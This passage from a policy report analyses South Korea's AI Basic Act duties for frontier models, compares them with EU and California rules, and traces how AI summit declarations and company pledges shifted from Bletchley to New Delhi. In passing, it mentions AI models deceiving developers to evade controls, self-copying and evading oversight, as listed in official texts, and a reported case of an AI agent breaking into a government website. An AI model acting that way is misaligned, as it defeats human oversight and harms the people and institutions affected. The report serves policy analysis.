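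Other proposals would affect the largest models. Legislators introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This would fill a gap, because the state could designate a model that had not reached a compute threshold. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.

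The ministry is preparing its own revision. In March it set up a group of about 50 people from universities, industry and civil society, and in September a smaller team began turning their ideas into legal text, with changes planned for the last quarter of the year. An official told 이 that the team might draft two or more versions of an article if opinions on it were sharply divided. BSA, a member of the larger group, expects that group to consider whether training compute is still a suitable criterion and who should bear the duties. In November the national AI strategy council decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defence and security, where it wants separate legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

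The ministry's budget is a better guide than any of these plans to how seriously it will enforce the duty, because enforcement requires people who can read the companies' submissions and know enough to question them. For 2027 the ministry planned to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, and over six trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) takes these figures from data that Lee Ju-hee, a governing-party legislator, obtained from the ministry.

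### How the duty compares with European and Californian law

According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), Korean officials described the duty as a world first. That is true only among countries, since the European Union's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect three weeks before Korea's law. The ministry took account of foreign rules when it chose the 10^26 threshold, and President Biden had used the same figure in a 2023 executive order that his successor revoked.

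| | South Korea | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Other conditions | Most advanced technology, and a risk of widespread serious harm | None at first, but a developer can contest its status, and the Commission can add smaller models | Most duties apply only to developers with revenue above US$500 million |
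| First incident report | 24 hours (draft) | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest fine | 30 million won (about US$21,000) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation |

The European threshold is ten times lower. If the developer of the smaller model in the earlier example used 1.7 × 10^13 tokens instead of 1.5 × 10^13, training would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations. The EU would then presume that the model posed a systemic risk, but it would still fall below the thresholds in Korea and California. A lower threshold catches more harmless models, but it also misses fewer risky ones that need less computing power because their developers trained them efficiently or copied a stronger model's answers.

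BSA says Korea's 24-hour reporting deadline is out of step with EU and California law, but its comparison with the EU is wrong. The EU deadlines it cites, of two to 15 days, apply to high-risk AI systems, a category closer to Korea's high-impact AI. The EU requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The comparison with California is fair, because California's 24-hour rule applies only in emergencies.

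California's definition of a critical safety incident is also more specific than anything in the Korean draft. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks too, whereas the results required by Article 32 go to the minister, so foreign governments and researchers may learn little from them.

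Europe differs from Korea most in enforcement. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in September that the EU's AI Office was said to be already using its powers, while Korea had not yet finalized its instructions.

### Objections from companies and campaigners

Before the Act took effect, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry warned that it would make Korean AI less competitive, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025).

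The worry that the law will make startups less competitive is partly justified for the rules on labels and high-impact AI. A small company may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether its hiring software is covered, and many seem not to know, judging by the number of questions to the help desk. But few startups will come near Article 32's threshold of 10^26 operations. Reaching it would cost about US$140 million, using the 2023 chips described above at 40% of their peak speed and assuming a price of US$2 an hour for each.

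A startup that adapts somebody else's very large model is the exception. BSA objects that such a company cannot assess risks from a stage it took no part in, because it cannot see the original training data or test results. The objection is a good one, but if the company's duties were limited to the risks of its own changes, as BSA proposes, nobody would have to assess the rest of a model that was now over the threshold. The ministry could reasonably ask the original developer to share its test results in such cases.

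ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, calls compute thresholds blunt, objects to paperwork-heavy reporting, and favors judging AI by its performance. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but developers know how much they have used before they release a model, and tests of dangerous abilities are still unreliable. It makes sense to use compute to decide which models to examine closely, and tests to decide what to do about them. The Korean law uses compute to select models but leaves most of the testing and response to the companies.

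BSA wants the ministry to postpone the notice until it has finished revising the Act. In its December 2025 comments on the draft Decree, the group had already asked for companies' obligations to be suspended (BSA (2025)), so it objects to more than the timing. Companies might have to redo some work, but a developer of a model this large should be assessing its dangers anyway, and most of the leading ones promised to do so in the Seoul commitments.

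BSA makes a stronger point about incident reports. If companies must report any risk that comes true, they have a reason to list fewer risks. The ministry could avoid this by naming the harms companies must report, as California does. BSA would limit the list to harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage, which would leave out near misses.

The civil society groups argued that the definition of AI subject to safety duties was too narrow and, according to the headline of the Resource Centre's account, that penalties would come too late. They are right about penalties. Their argument about scope is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a rule for the gravest dangers should start with the few most capable models. The extra condition about serious risk is harder to defend, and the ministry could drop it without burdening any small company.

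The Act also does little for people after an AI has harmed them. In November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a lawyer in Seoul, criticised it for unclear duties and for lacking procedures to assign responsibility and compensate victims when an AI acts on its own and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Korea's liability laws may cover part of this, but proving who was at fault would be difficult.

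### Can one country's law spread safety duties abroad?

A law can change what companies do in other countries if it is cheaper for them to follow one set of rules everywhere. European rules on privacy and chemicals have had this effect, and AI safety rules should be well suited to it because a developer usually sells the same model in every country. The results of a test carried out for Seoul are therefore also relevant to the model's users in Brazil, and safeguards built into the model apply there too.

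The Act has already had some influence of this kind, at least in written guidance. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a notice from the US Commerce Department, advises American companies to assess compliance before launching a product in Korea and mentions large-scale advanced AI. The same department had objected to foreign regulation of American technology companies in 2025. The notice is ordinary export advice, but it treats the Korean duty as something companies have to deal with.

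Korea's influence beyond that is probably small. A developer large enough to come under Article 32 also has to comply with EU and California law, which set more detailed rules and far larger fines. It can probably adapt the same documents for Korea. Korean law would add something only where it required more, and at present the only such requirement is the 24-hour report, which is still in draft.

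Korea's bargaining position is also weak. After the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, Ha warned in August that American export controls on the best models could return at any time. A government that fears losing access to these models is unlikely to threaten to block them. The EU has this problem too, but its market is much larger.

Other governments might still copy the law, even if it has little effect on companies. Korea has shown that a middle power can put a duty on the largest models into national law with almost no opposition in parliament, but there is no good evidence yet that anyone has followed its example. New York, where companies have started registering under a state law that takes effect in 2027, chose a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for independent assessments, compulsory incident reports and a new regulator.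 Its government cited the danger of agents acting outside their instructions, and OpenAI had told it in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website (김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*, describes both the New York law and the Australian plans). That incident explains Australia's plans much better than Korea's example does.

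## How the India summit's official programme handled safety

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 covered a much wider range of topics than Korea's law does, and nothing it produced is binding. India assigned one of the summit's seven working groups to safety. That group planned an online collection of AI tests called the Trusted AI Commons and wrote a guidance note for governments drafting AI policy. The organisers regard this as proof that the summit took safety seriously. Critics say the official results dropped the gravest risks.

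### How India built the agenda

The IndiaAI Mission, a programme of India's IT ministry, organised the summit. Its chief executive, Abhishek Singh, described three main goals in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before the opening. Governments would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation. India would present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world". The summit would also promote wider access to computing power, data and algorithms, especially for the Global South. None of these goals concerns safety, though Singh insisted that the safety and security of frontier models were still up for discussion.

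The programme had three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, called chakras. India chaired every group alongside co-chairs from abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. An IndiaAI Mission director quoted by IIT Madras, an Indian technical university, said the groups brought together experts from 112 countries and international organisations. The table lists each group's focus, taken from the government background paper *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), and its main products, taken from the New Delhi Declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

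| Working group | Focus | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Skills and fair transitions for workers | Reskilling principles, workforce playbook |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that works for diverse communities | Platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards | Trusted AI Commons, guidance note |
| Science | Scientific collaboration using AI | Network of research institutions |
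| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI that uses less energy and fewer resources | Guiding principles, infrastructure playbook |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Access to the basic resources for AI | Charter on spreading access |
| AI for Economic Development and Social Good | Productivity and development | Global AI Impact Commons |

This structure largely determined how much attention safety would get. The declaration has one short passage for each group, so safety received about as much space as energy efficiency. Nicolas Miailhe, who organises AI safety meetings, told Transformer he worried that the breadth would dilute what Bletchley had started. He said that with seven chakras, a good consultant would advise pushing "one thing, maybe two".

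The programme also had little chance to influence the declaration's text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), sent to member states on 10 February, contains a draft with the safety passage already in its final wording, six days before the summit opened.

### The Safe and Trusted AI group

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the safety group, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. He had also led the committee that wrote India's domestic AI governance guidelines. The fullest account of the group's work is his interview with Carnegie India, a think tank, published as *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026).

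Only states and international organisations could join the group. Ravindran corrected his interviewer when she seemed to suggest that companies had taken part. Excluding companies meant that no developer could weaken the group's work from the inside. It also meant that the group lacked the people who know most about frontier models and was writing for governments, most of which have no frontier models to govern.

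The co-chairs agreed from the first day that regulation should not hold back the spread of AI. In the Singh and Ravindran interview, one of them recalled discussions about mechanisms and wording but no disagreement about what the group's products should focus on. He meant this as praise for his colleagues, but the group would surely have argued if it had tried to decide which abilities make a model too dangerous to release.

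### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons, as it was called by February 2026, was originally the "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". The government used the earlier name in December 2025, when it announced a meeting in Chennai to discuss the project, with a closed session for the working group. The Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) describes the project as a set of shared datasets, benchmarks and governance resources.

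The organisers don't seem to have explained the name change. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) takes the original proposal as a sign that India remained committed to discussing safety, even though the word does not appear in the declaration. That would be more persuasive if the project had kept the word in its name. The renaming may have been harmless, since the contents sound much the same, and the international network of safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name in the same month as the Chennai meeting.

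*India AI Summit*, a commentary by the Kochi think tank CPPR, describes the plan in the most detail. The Commons is meant to be a repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, methods for red teaming and auditing, and ways of reducing bias. It is open to anyone but was designed with countries with few resources in mind. A government could adapt a test from the repository and apply it under its own rules. CPPR gives the example of a Nigerian or Tanzanian official who wants to check whether an AI system is fair before the state buys it.

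India is to host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. Contributions would be voluntary, and nothing would be binding. CPPR reports that UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore, had endorsed the Commons by the end of February, but the United States had not.

The Commons' main weakness is a lack of money. In June 2026 Ravindran told listeners that it had not received enough funding to develop anything itself. It would therefore begin by collecting other people's tools and making them easier to find, in the hope that users would notice the gaps and somebody would pay to fill them. He said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA had all been happy to support the idea. Any of the four could easily have paid for a modest testing programme, so their support seems to have been mostly goodwill.

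The Commons was still not open four months after the summit. The team had started gathering material, and the OECD had agreed to highlight it in its own collections, but Ravindran said only that an announcement would come soon. In mid-2026 the Indian and Japanese prime ministers encouraged institutions to "explore cooperation" through the Commons, according to PMIndia's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The wording suggests that the Commons did not yet offer institutions much to cooperate on.

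The Global AI Impact Commons, a similarly named product from another working group, got further. It collects examples of AI that has helped farmers, students, patients or courts, with notes on what it would take to copy them elsewhere. It already had a website and several case studies, and its team was working with philanthropic funders. Singh and colleagues describe its entry on Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that African countries are now piloting. The Impact Commons was in use before the summit's library of safety tests had opened, which suggests that the organisers and funders put more effort into spreading AI's benefits than into safety testing.

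Even a well-funded Trusted AI Commons would do little directly about catastrophic risks. The published descriptions mention none of them, and an open library could not safely hold detailed tests for the most dangerous abilities. The Commons could help indirectly by teaching more countries how to test models, as the Asian institutes' joint exercises do. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* criticises the safety group for concentrating on technical tools when countries also need legal and social institutions to act on the results. This criticism is reasonable, although regulators also cannot do much without tests.

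### The guidance note

The group's other product contains fewer mechanisms. Just before the summit, Transformer described it as a "global governance framework for AI" with few details available. The draft declaration from the same week called it a "voluntary guidance note", and it was released as one.

The note lists issues that a national AI policy should address and leaves each government to decide how. Ravindran acknowledged that it is neither a framework nor a policy that a country could adopt as it stands. He said almost none of the countries that backed it would have done so if the group had made it prescriptive.

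He said the note covers both regulation and what he calls enablement, such as training people and providing computing power. The first draft borrowed principles from India's domestic guidelines, which also favour self-regulation, voluntary commitments and ways of reporting incidents. He said the group carried over parts of the system those guidelines propose, but did not say which. Incident reporting would be the most useful part for addressing catastrophic risks.

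It is unclear whether the note mentions severe risks. Neither Ravindran's description nor the prime ministers' statement suggests that it does. Later in the Singh and Ravindran interview, the host asked Ravindran how well existing frameworks were keeping up with frontier models that can find and exploit software flaws by themselves. He did not cite the note in response, though this was an obvious opportunity to do so if it covered the subject.

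The number of countries that endorsed each document is also slightly uncertain. Carnegie India says 22 countries endorsed the guidance note, while CPPR gives the same figure for the Commons. The same countries may have endorsed both, since the declaration treats the note as part of the Commons. But IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists them as separate documents, so Carnegie India or CPPR may have attached the figure to the wrong one.

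The note has been used officially at least once. According to PMIndia, the two prime ministers highlighted its principles, though Japan had co-chaired the group that wrote it. In their statement, they also acknowledged that highly capable frontier models have advanced cyber abilities that people could misuse, but they presented this as their own concern and did not attribute it to the note.

### What the United States and China did in New Delhi

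Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, led the American delegation. His rejection of global AI governance got most of the attention, but he spent much of his speech promoting American AI to other governments. He told them they could achieve "AI sovereignty" by owning and using the best technology for their own purposes, with America as their partner. He said complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country.

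Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) lists several new schemes that supported this offer, including a Tech Corps to help countries use AI, a programme to include partners' leading AI companies in American export packages, and new sources of finance. The closest thing to safety work was an initiative on standards for AI agents by CAISI, the renamed American safety institute. During the summit India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on technology supply chains.

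The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a year after refusing to sign the Paris statement. Brookings suggests that this might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. But the United States stayed out of the Trusted AI Commons, which is entirely voluntary, and this counts against that reading. A simpler explanation is that the declaration contained no demands on the United States and nothing it disliked.

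China kept a low profile. Its delegation, led by Chen Jiachang, the vice-minister for science and technology, was smaller than the one in Paris and gave fewer speeches, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an American think tank. In Paris, Chinese participants had launched a national AI safety and development association with some fanfare. In New Delhi, Chen repeated familiar calls for global cooperation and praised open-source AI. He promoted China's own AI conference in Shanghai but did not mention the cooperation organisation China had announced there the year before.

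IAPS suggests that China's limited role may have been due to the Chinese New Year holiday, which coincided with the summit. Reports beforehand had also said that China meant to watch and learn. China wanted more international governance of AI, while the United States wanted none, but none of these accounts describes either delegation raising catastrophic risks in its official speeches. Their silence mattered more than that of other governments because the leading AI developers are based in these two countries.

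### Did the summit sideline safety?

Abhishek Singh told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He accepted that the risks remained, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence, but said that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

This argument is poor because people at Bletchley were mostly worried about models that did not exist yet, and two quiet years are little evidence of what much stronger models will do. The timing was also awkward because, as Transformer points out, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned only the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

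Ravindran made a better case for the same agenda. He argued that AI could improve basic health care, schooling and government services for enormous numbers of people in the Global South, and that it would be wrong to start the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". He wanted countries to start using AI and work out the necessary safeguards as they went. When the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, opened the summit, he likewise spoke of harnessing the benefits and then finding "collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

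Ravindran would be right about where to start if the risk really were one in a million. His argument depends on that number, but he gave no source for it and probably meant it as rhetoric, and experts disagree about the real figure far more than his phrasing allows. He also suggested that existential risk is a fine topic for countries that do not rely on AI for basic services. This seems backwards for at least some catastrophic risks, because a country that runs its clinics and benefit payments on AI has more to lose when someone attacks those systems.

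His own later remarks support this objection, since they show that frontier risk had become a practical problem for India by June, four months after the summit. He said that hardly anyone had expected the new models' hacking abilities, and that they were alarming if India was complacent. He still expected things to settle into a new balance and did not think the danger was as catastrophic as people could make it out to be. He wanted India to use such models quickly to repair its own software, but it would have to rely on foreign ones, and what he called "two countries" controlled access to the strongest.

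### The claim that 60 percent of events were about safety

Ravindran also disputed the press's account of the summit, saying that a good fraction of its events and discussions had been about safety, "more than 60 percent, I would say". If true, this would be strong evidence for his view. The summit had over 500 sessions, according to Nadkarni in *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*, so 60 percent would be more than 300.

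In the transcript, however, the 60 percent covers "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie India's summary of the episode lists safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, and leaving out access makes the figure sound more impressive. The transcript is machine-made and may contain errors, but it is clear enough that he counted access and collaboration because he thinks they contribute to the safe use of AI.

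If the organisers had divided the sessions evenly among the seven working groups, Safe and Trusted AI would have accounted for one-seventh of them, or about 71 out of 500. Adding the two groups concerned with access and inclusion, and the science group, which was largely about collaboration, would bring the share to four-sevenths, or 57%. The real division is unknown, but a total close to Ravindran's is compatible with a programme in which six out of seven sessions were about something other than safety.

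Even the smaller number would overstate how much of the programme covered catastrophic risks, because the organisers used "safety" very broadly. Ravindran includes job losses under the term. The Press Information Bureau's background paper gives three examples of India's work on safe and accountable AI, and one is a plan to make AI affordable for informal workers. Both subjects are worthwhile, but a session on either would not keep biological weapons or loss of control on the agenda.

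IndiaAI lists 12 documents as the summit's official results, which are easier to count than its sessions. Two are the safety group's products, and the only one with "safety" in its title is about children. Titles are a crude measure, but these do not suggest that safety took up most of the summit.

The summit still addressed frontier risks. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. A session listed in Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* dealt with how policymakers could coordinate on safety as frontier AI outpaced the institutions meant to govern it. Brookings reported a good deal of discussion about how to test models too capable for existing benchmarks, and concluded that safety remained on the agenda as a practical problem of testing and standards. That is a fair description of the discussions,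 which were an improvement on those in Paris.

### What the critics wanted, and whom earlier talks left out

The critics mostly complain that the summit's official outcome did not reflect those discussions. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks had not reached the official outcome. IAPS similarly notes that company leaders talked of superintelligence within a few years, while the declaration never mentions frontier AI. The company pledges made in New Delhi also dealt mainly with usage data and languages. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on these risks and would probably have wanted more from any summit, but the published texts support Brakel's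 claim about the official outcome.

Other critics had nearly the opposite worry. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) accuse the summit of moving away from both governance and safety, though they care most about corporate power and accountability. They cite an Indian digital rights group's mapping of the agenda, which found little room for either despite the talk of democratising AI. Civil society groups were kept out of the main discussions on the day the technology chiefs attended. Much of the space that catastrophic risk lost seems to have gone to investment and national showcases, not to the people who think catastrophic risk distracts from present harms.

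Researchers who work with the Global South had an older complaint. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream conversations about AI safety had not adequately included the expertise or realities of poorer countries. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, agreed and called this a flaw in the safety field. The Seoul summit is evidence for their criticism, since India, Brazil and South Africa were all missing from its leaders' declaration, as Singh and colleagues note.

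The exclusion caused practical problems. Ravindran said the Global South lacks benchmarks and datasets for checking frontier models before using them, and even a shared understanding of what safety means there. Testers who work only in English would also miss weaknesses like those Singapore's red-teaming challenge had just found in regional languages. Some of these weaknesses could also be relevant to dangerous capabilities.

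Adams and her partners launched a research network at the summit to fill part of the gap. Transformer called it the Global South Research Network on AI Safety. By June, Ravindran was calling what appears to be the same body the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI, a name without the word "safety", which the Commons also dropped.

There is a strong case for including poorer countries, and including them does not require leaving out the gravest risks. An engineered pandemic would probably do the most harm where hospitals are weakest. Countries that build no frontier models also have more reason than most to ask what those models can do, because they have no other way to find out.

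Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative doubted that a meeting open to everyone could deal with such questions. She asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country that develops no advanced AI. She and her co-authors had proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. A small group of leading countries and companies would handle the safety of advanced AI, and a larger group would discuss how the technology can serve the public.

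That would probably produce firmer results on catastrophic risks if the United States and China both came willing to talk, but the New Delhi summit gave little reason to expect that. It would also make permanent the exclusion that Adams objects to. India had the standing to argue for a third option, in which poorer countries press the leading developers and their governments about severe risks as well as access, but in its official programme it mostly asked them about access.

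## How summit declarations and company pledges changed from Bletchley to New Delhi

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of catastrophe, and ministers in Seoul described it in more detail. The Paris statement left out almost all of these warnings, and the New Delhi Declaration left out the rest. Company pledges also moved away from severe risks. Companies promised in Seoul to set limits on such risks, while in New Delhi they promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

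### What the governments agreed to

The 28 countries at Bletchley Park warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The UK government's policy paper *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the substantial risks, meaning that a system might pursue something its developers did not want and they might struggle to correct it. The declaration does not use the phrase "loss of control".

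Six months later, the leaders who met in Seoul issued a vaguer statement. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) treated safety as one of three goals and supported cooperation between safety institutes, but did not describe any particular catastrophe.

Their ministers went much further the next day. In their statement, as published by the Australian government, they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. No other declaration in the summit series describes loss of control so fully.

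The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The Paris statement, issued when the proposals were due, does not mention thresholds, though officials may have kept working on them in private.

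China, Brazil and Ireland had backed the Bletchley text but did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The statement, the most detailed official warning about catastrophic risk, therefore never had the support of both the United States and China.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
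| Catastrophic harm | Named | Not mentioned | "Severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Issues of control and alignment | Not mentioned | Evading oversight, deception, self-copying | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Frontier AI | Main subject | One sentence | Main subject of the safety part | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Risk thresholds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Plan to identify them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
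| Follow-up | Meeting in 2024; scientific network | Meeting in France; links between safety institutes | Proposals before the meeting in France | UN dialogue; a list of other events | "Continued cooperation" |
| Signed or endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

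The summit texts also differ in how much they seek to build on earlier summits. In Seoul, leaders and ministers both cited Bletchley as their starting point. In Paris, governments praised Bletchley and Seoul but moved on to other priorities, according to the copy of their statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The New Delhi Declaration mentions none of the three earlier summits.

### Counting the words

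The counts below cover the body of each text, excluding titles, headings, lists of signatories and the Seoul leaders' separate annex on safety science. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based". "Safety" includes names such as "AI Safety Summit" but not the word "safe". The last column is for contrast.

| Text | Safety | Risk | Frontier | Catastrophic | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 12 | 18 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
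| Seoul leaders | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers | 20 | 22 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New Delhi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The final version of the New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains none of the first four words, nor does it contain "safe", "harm", "danger", "threat" or "misuse". The Bletchley text is only about a third longer, so length does not explain their absence. The New Delhi text also does not mention ethical safeguards or transparency, although Nolan wrote that the declaration's ambitions included both.

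A count of zero is fairly good evidence that the drafters left a subject out, but the other counts are easy to misread. Seoul's ministers never wrote "catastrophic", so counting only that word would put their statement level with New Delhi's. But they wrote "severe" eight times, and most people would call the examples they gave catastrophic. In the Paris statement, two of the four uses of "safety" are in a sentence congratulating the earlier summits. Singh and colleagues describe a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi, but the word "existential" does not appear in the Bletchley text, whatever people said in the meetings.

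Counting nouns also misses how firmly governments committed themselves. The Bletchley signatories "resolve" to do something four times. The New Delhi signatories never "resolve" to do anything, and six times they only "take note" of a document or project.

The New Delhi text uses the word "security", which British officials now prefer for much of what they used to call safety. Governments there agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The phrase does not specify what needs securing or against whom. A generous reading could include biological weapons, but the rest of the sentence is about security in AI systems, which usually means protecting them from hackers.

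The counts also don't measure what governments do at home. South Korea, for example, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a month after its own binding duty for the largest models took effect. A declaration shows what its signatories all agreed to say at the time, and some of them would have said more on their own.

### Why the number of endorsements differs

Nolan reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted the declaration when it came out on 21 February. The Asia Group's *India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* (2026), written the following week, gives 89. The foreign ministry's list has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

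These figures are compatible if four more joined after the announcement. Comparing 88 with 90 would be a mistake because the 88 already included organisations. The ministry's list is the best of the three to use because it is the only one that names every endorser, although it does not show who joined late.

The Paris figures also vary. The Canadian government's copy lists 58 countries and two organisations, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* reports 61 countries and the same two organisations. Late additions may explain this too, though Climate Action does not name the three extra countries.

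India's government said it had delayed releasing the declaration by a day to get as many signatories as possible, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The signatories included the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. Getting all of them to sign was impressive diplomacy, but it is also a sign of how little the declaration requires of its signatories.

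The signatory lists give only partial evidence that broad support made weak wording unavoidable. Of the 28 countries that accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text, so a large group of its endorsers had once agreed to stronger language. The Seoul leaders' declaration had the fewest signatories and was still vague about the dangers. The host's priorities and the politics at the time probably mattered at least as much as the number of countries.

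### What American endorsement cost

The United States had refused to sign in Paris, but no published source shows that India changed any wording in exchange for US support in New Delhi. The whole draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February, including the passage on safety, is the same in substance as the final text, so any bargaining over the content had finished by then. But the Council's copy is marked "revised" and does not show what had changed since the previous version.

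Two of the declaration's headings may have been changed in negotiation. India had called its working groups "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but the matching headings in the declaration are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". Both changes would have suited the Trump administration, which had taken "safety" out of the name of its institute and was hostile to inclusion programmes. But another government could have asked for them, or India could have made them itself, as it seems to have done when it renamed the Trusted AI Commons.

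The Paris statement uses the word "governance" five times and commits to starting a UN dialogue on the subject, which Washington opposed. It also refers to human rights and gender equality. The New Delhi Declaration has none of these and does not mention the United Nations. The American government could therefore endorse it without contradicting Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global AI governance a day earlier. The declaration also describes its frameworks as voluntary and non-binding, as Brookings points out.

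If the New Delhi declaration made concessions to the United States, they were mostly in its language about governance. The warnings about catastrophe were already missing from the Paris statement, which the United States refused to sign, and India had shown little interest in restoring them. American pressure may have removed the last few uses of "safety", but it cannot explain most of the change since Seoul.

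### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments were more demanding than any of the governments' texts. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces their eight clauses, which apply only to frontier AI. The companies defined that term in almost the same words that governments had used at Bletchley, which is good evidence that the first summit influenced the second.

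Under the central promise, a company decides what level of severe risk would be intolerable and gives specific examples. It then checks how close its models are to that level and adds safeguards where necessary. If the safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level, the company does not develop or release the model.

Suppose a developer decides that substantial help with making a pathogen would be intolerable, and tests show that its new model gives such help. The pledge still allows the developer to release the model if it judges that filters and monitoring bring the remaining risk below the threshold. The developer chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the safeguards, although it is supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate.

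The pledge also allows other exceptions. Companies need to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and they may withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do them disproportionate harm. They can also change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why.

| Seoul clause | What companies promised in Seoul | Closest promise in New Delhi |
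|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | None |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether models breach them | None |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| IV | Do not develop or release a model if safeguards cannot do this | None |
| V | Keep investing in better assessment and safeguards | Improve testing across languages and cultures |
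| VI | Assign people and resources to carry out the promises | None |
| VII | Tell the public how this is going, and tell governments more | Publish anonymised, combined data on how people use AI |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks | None |

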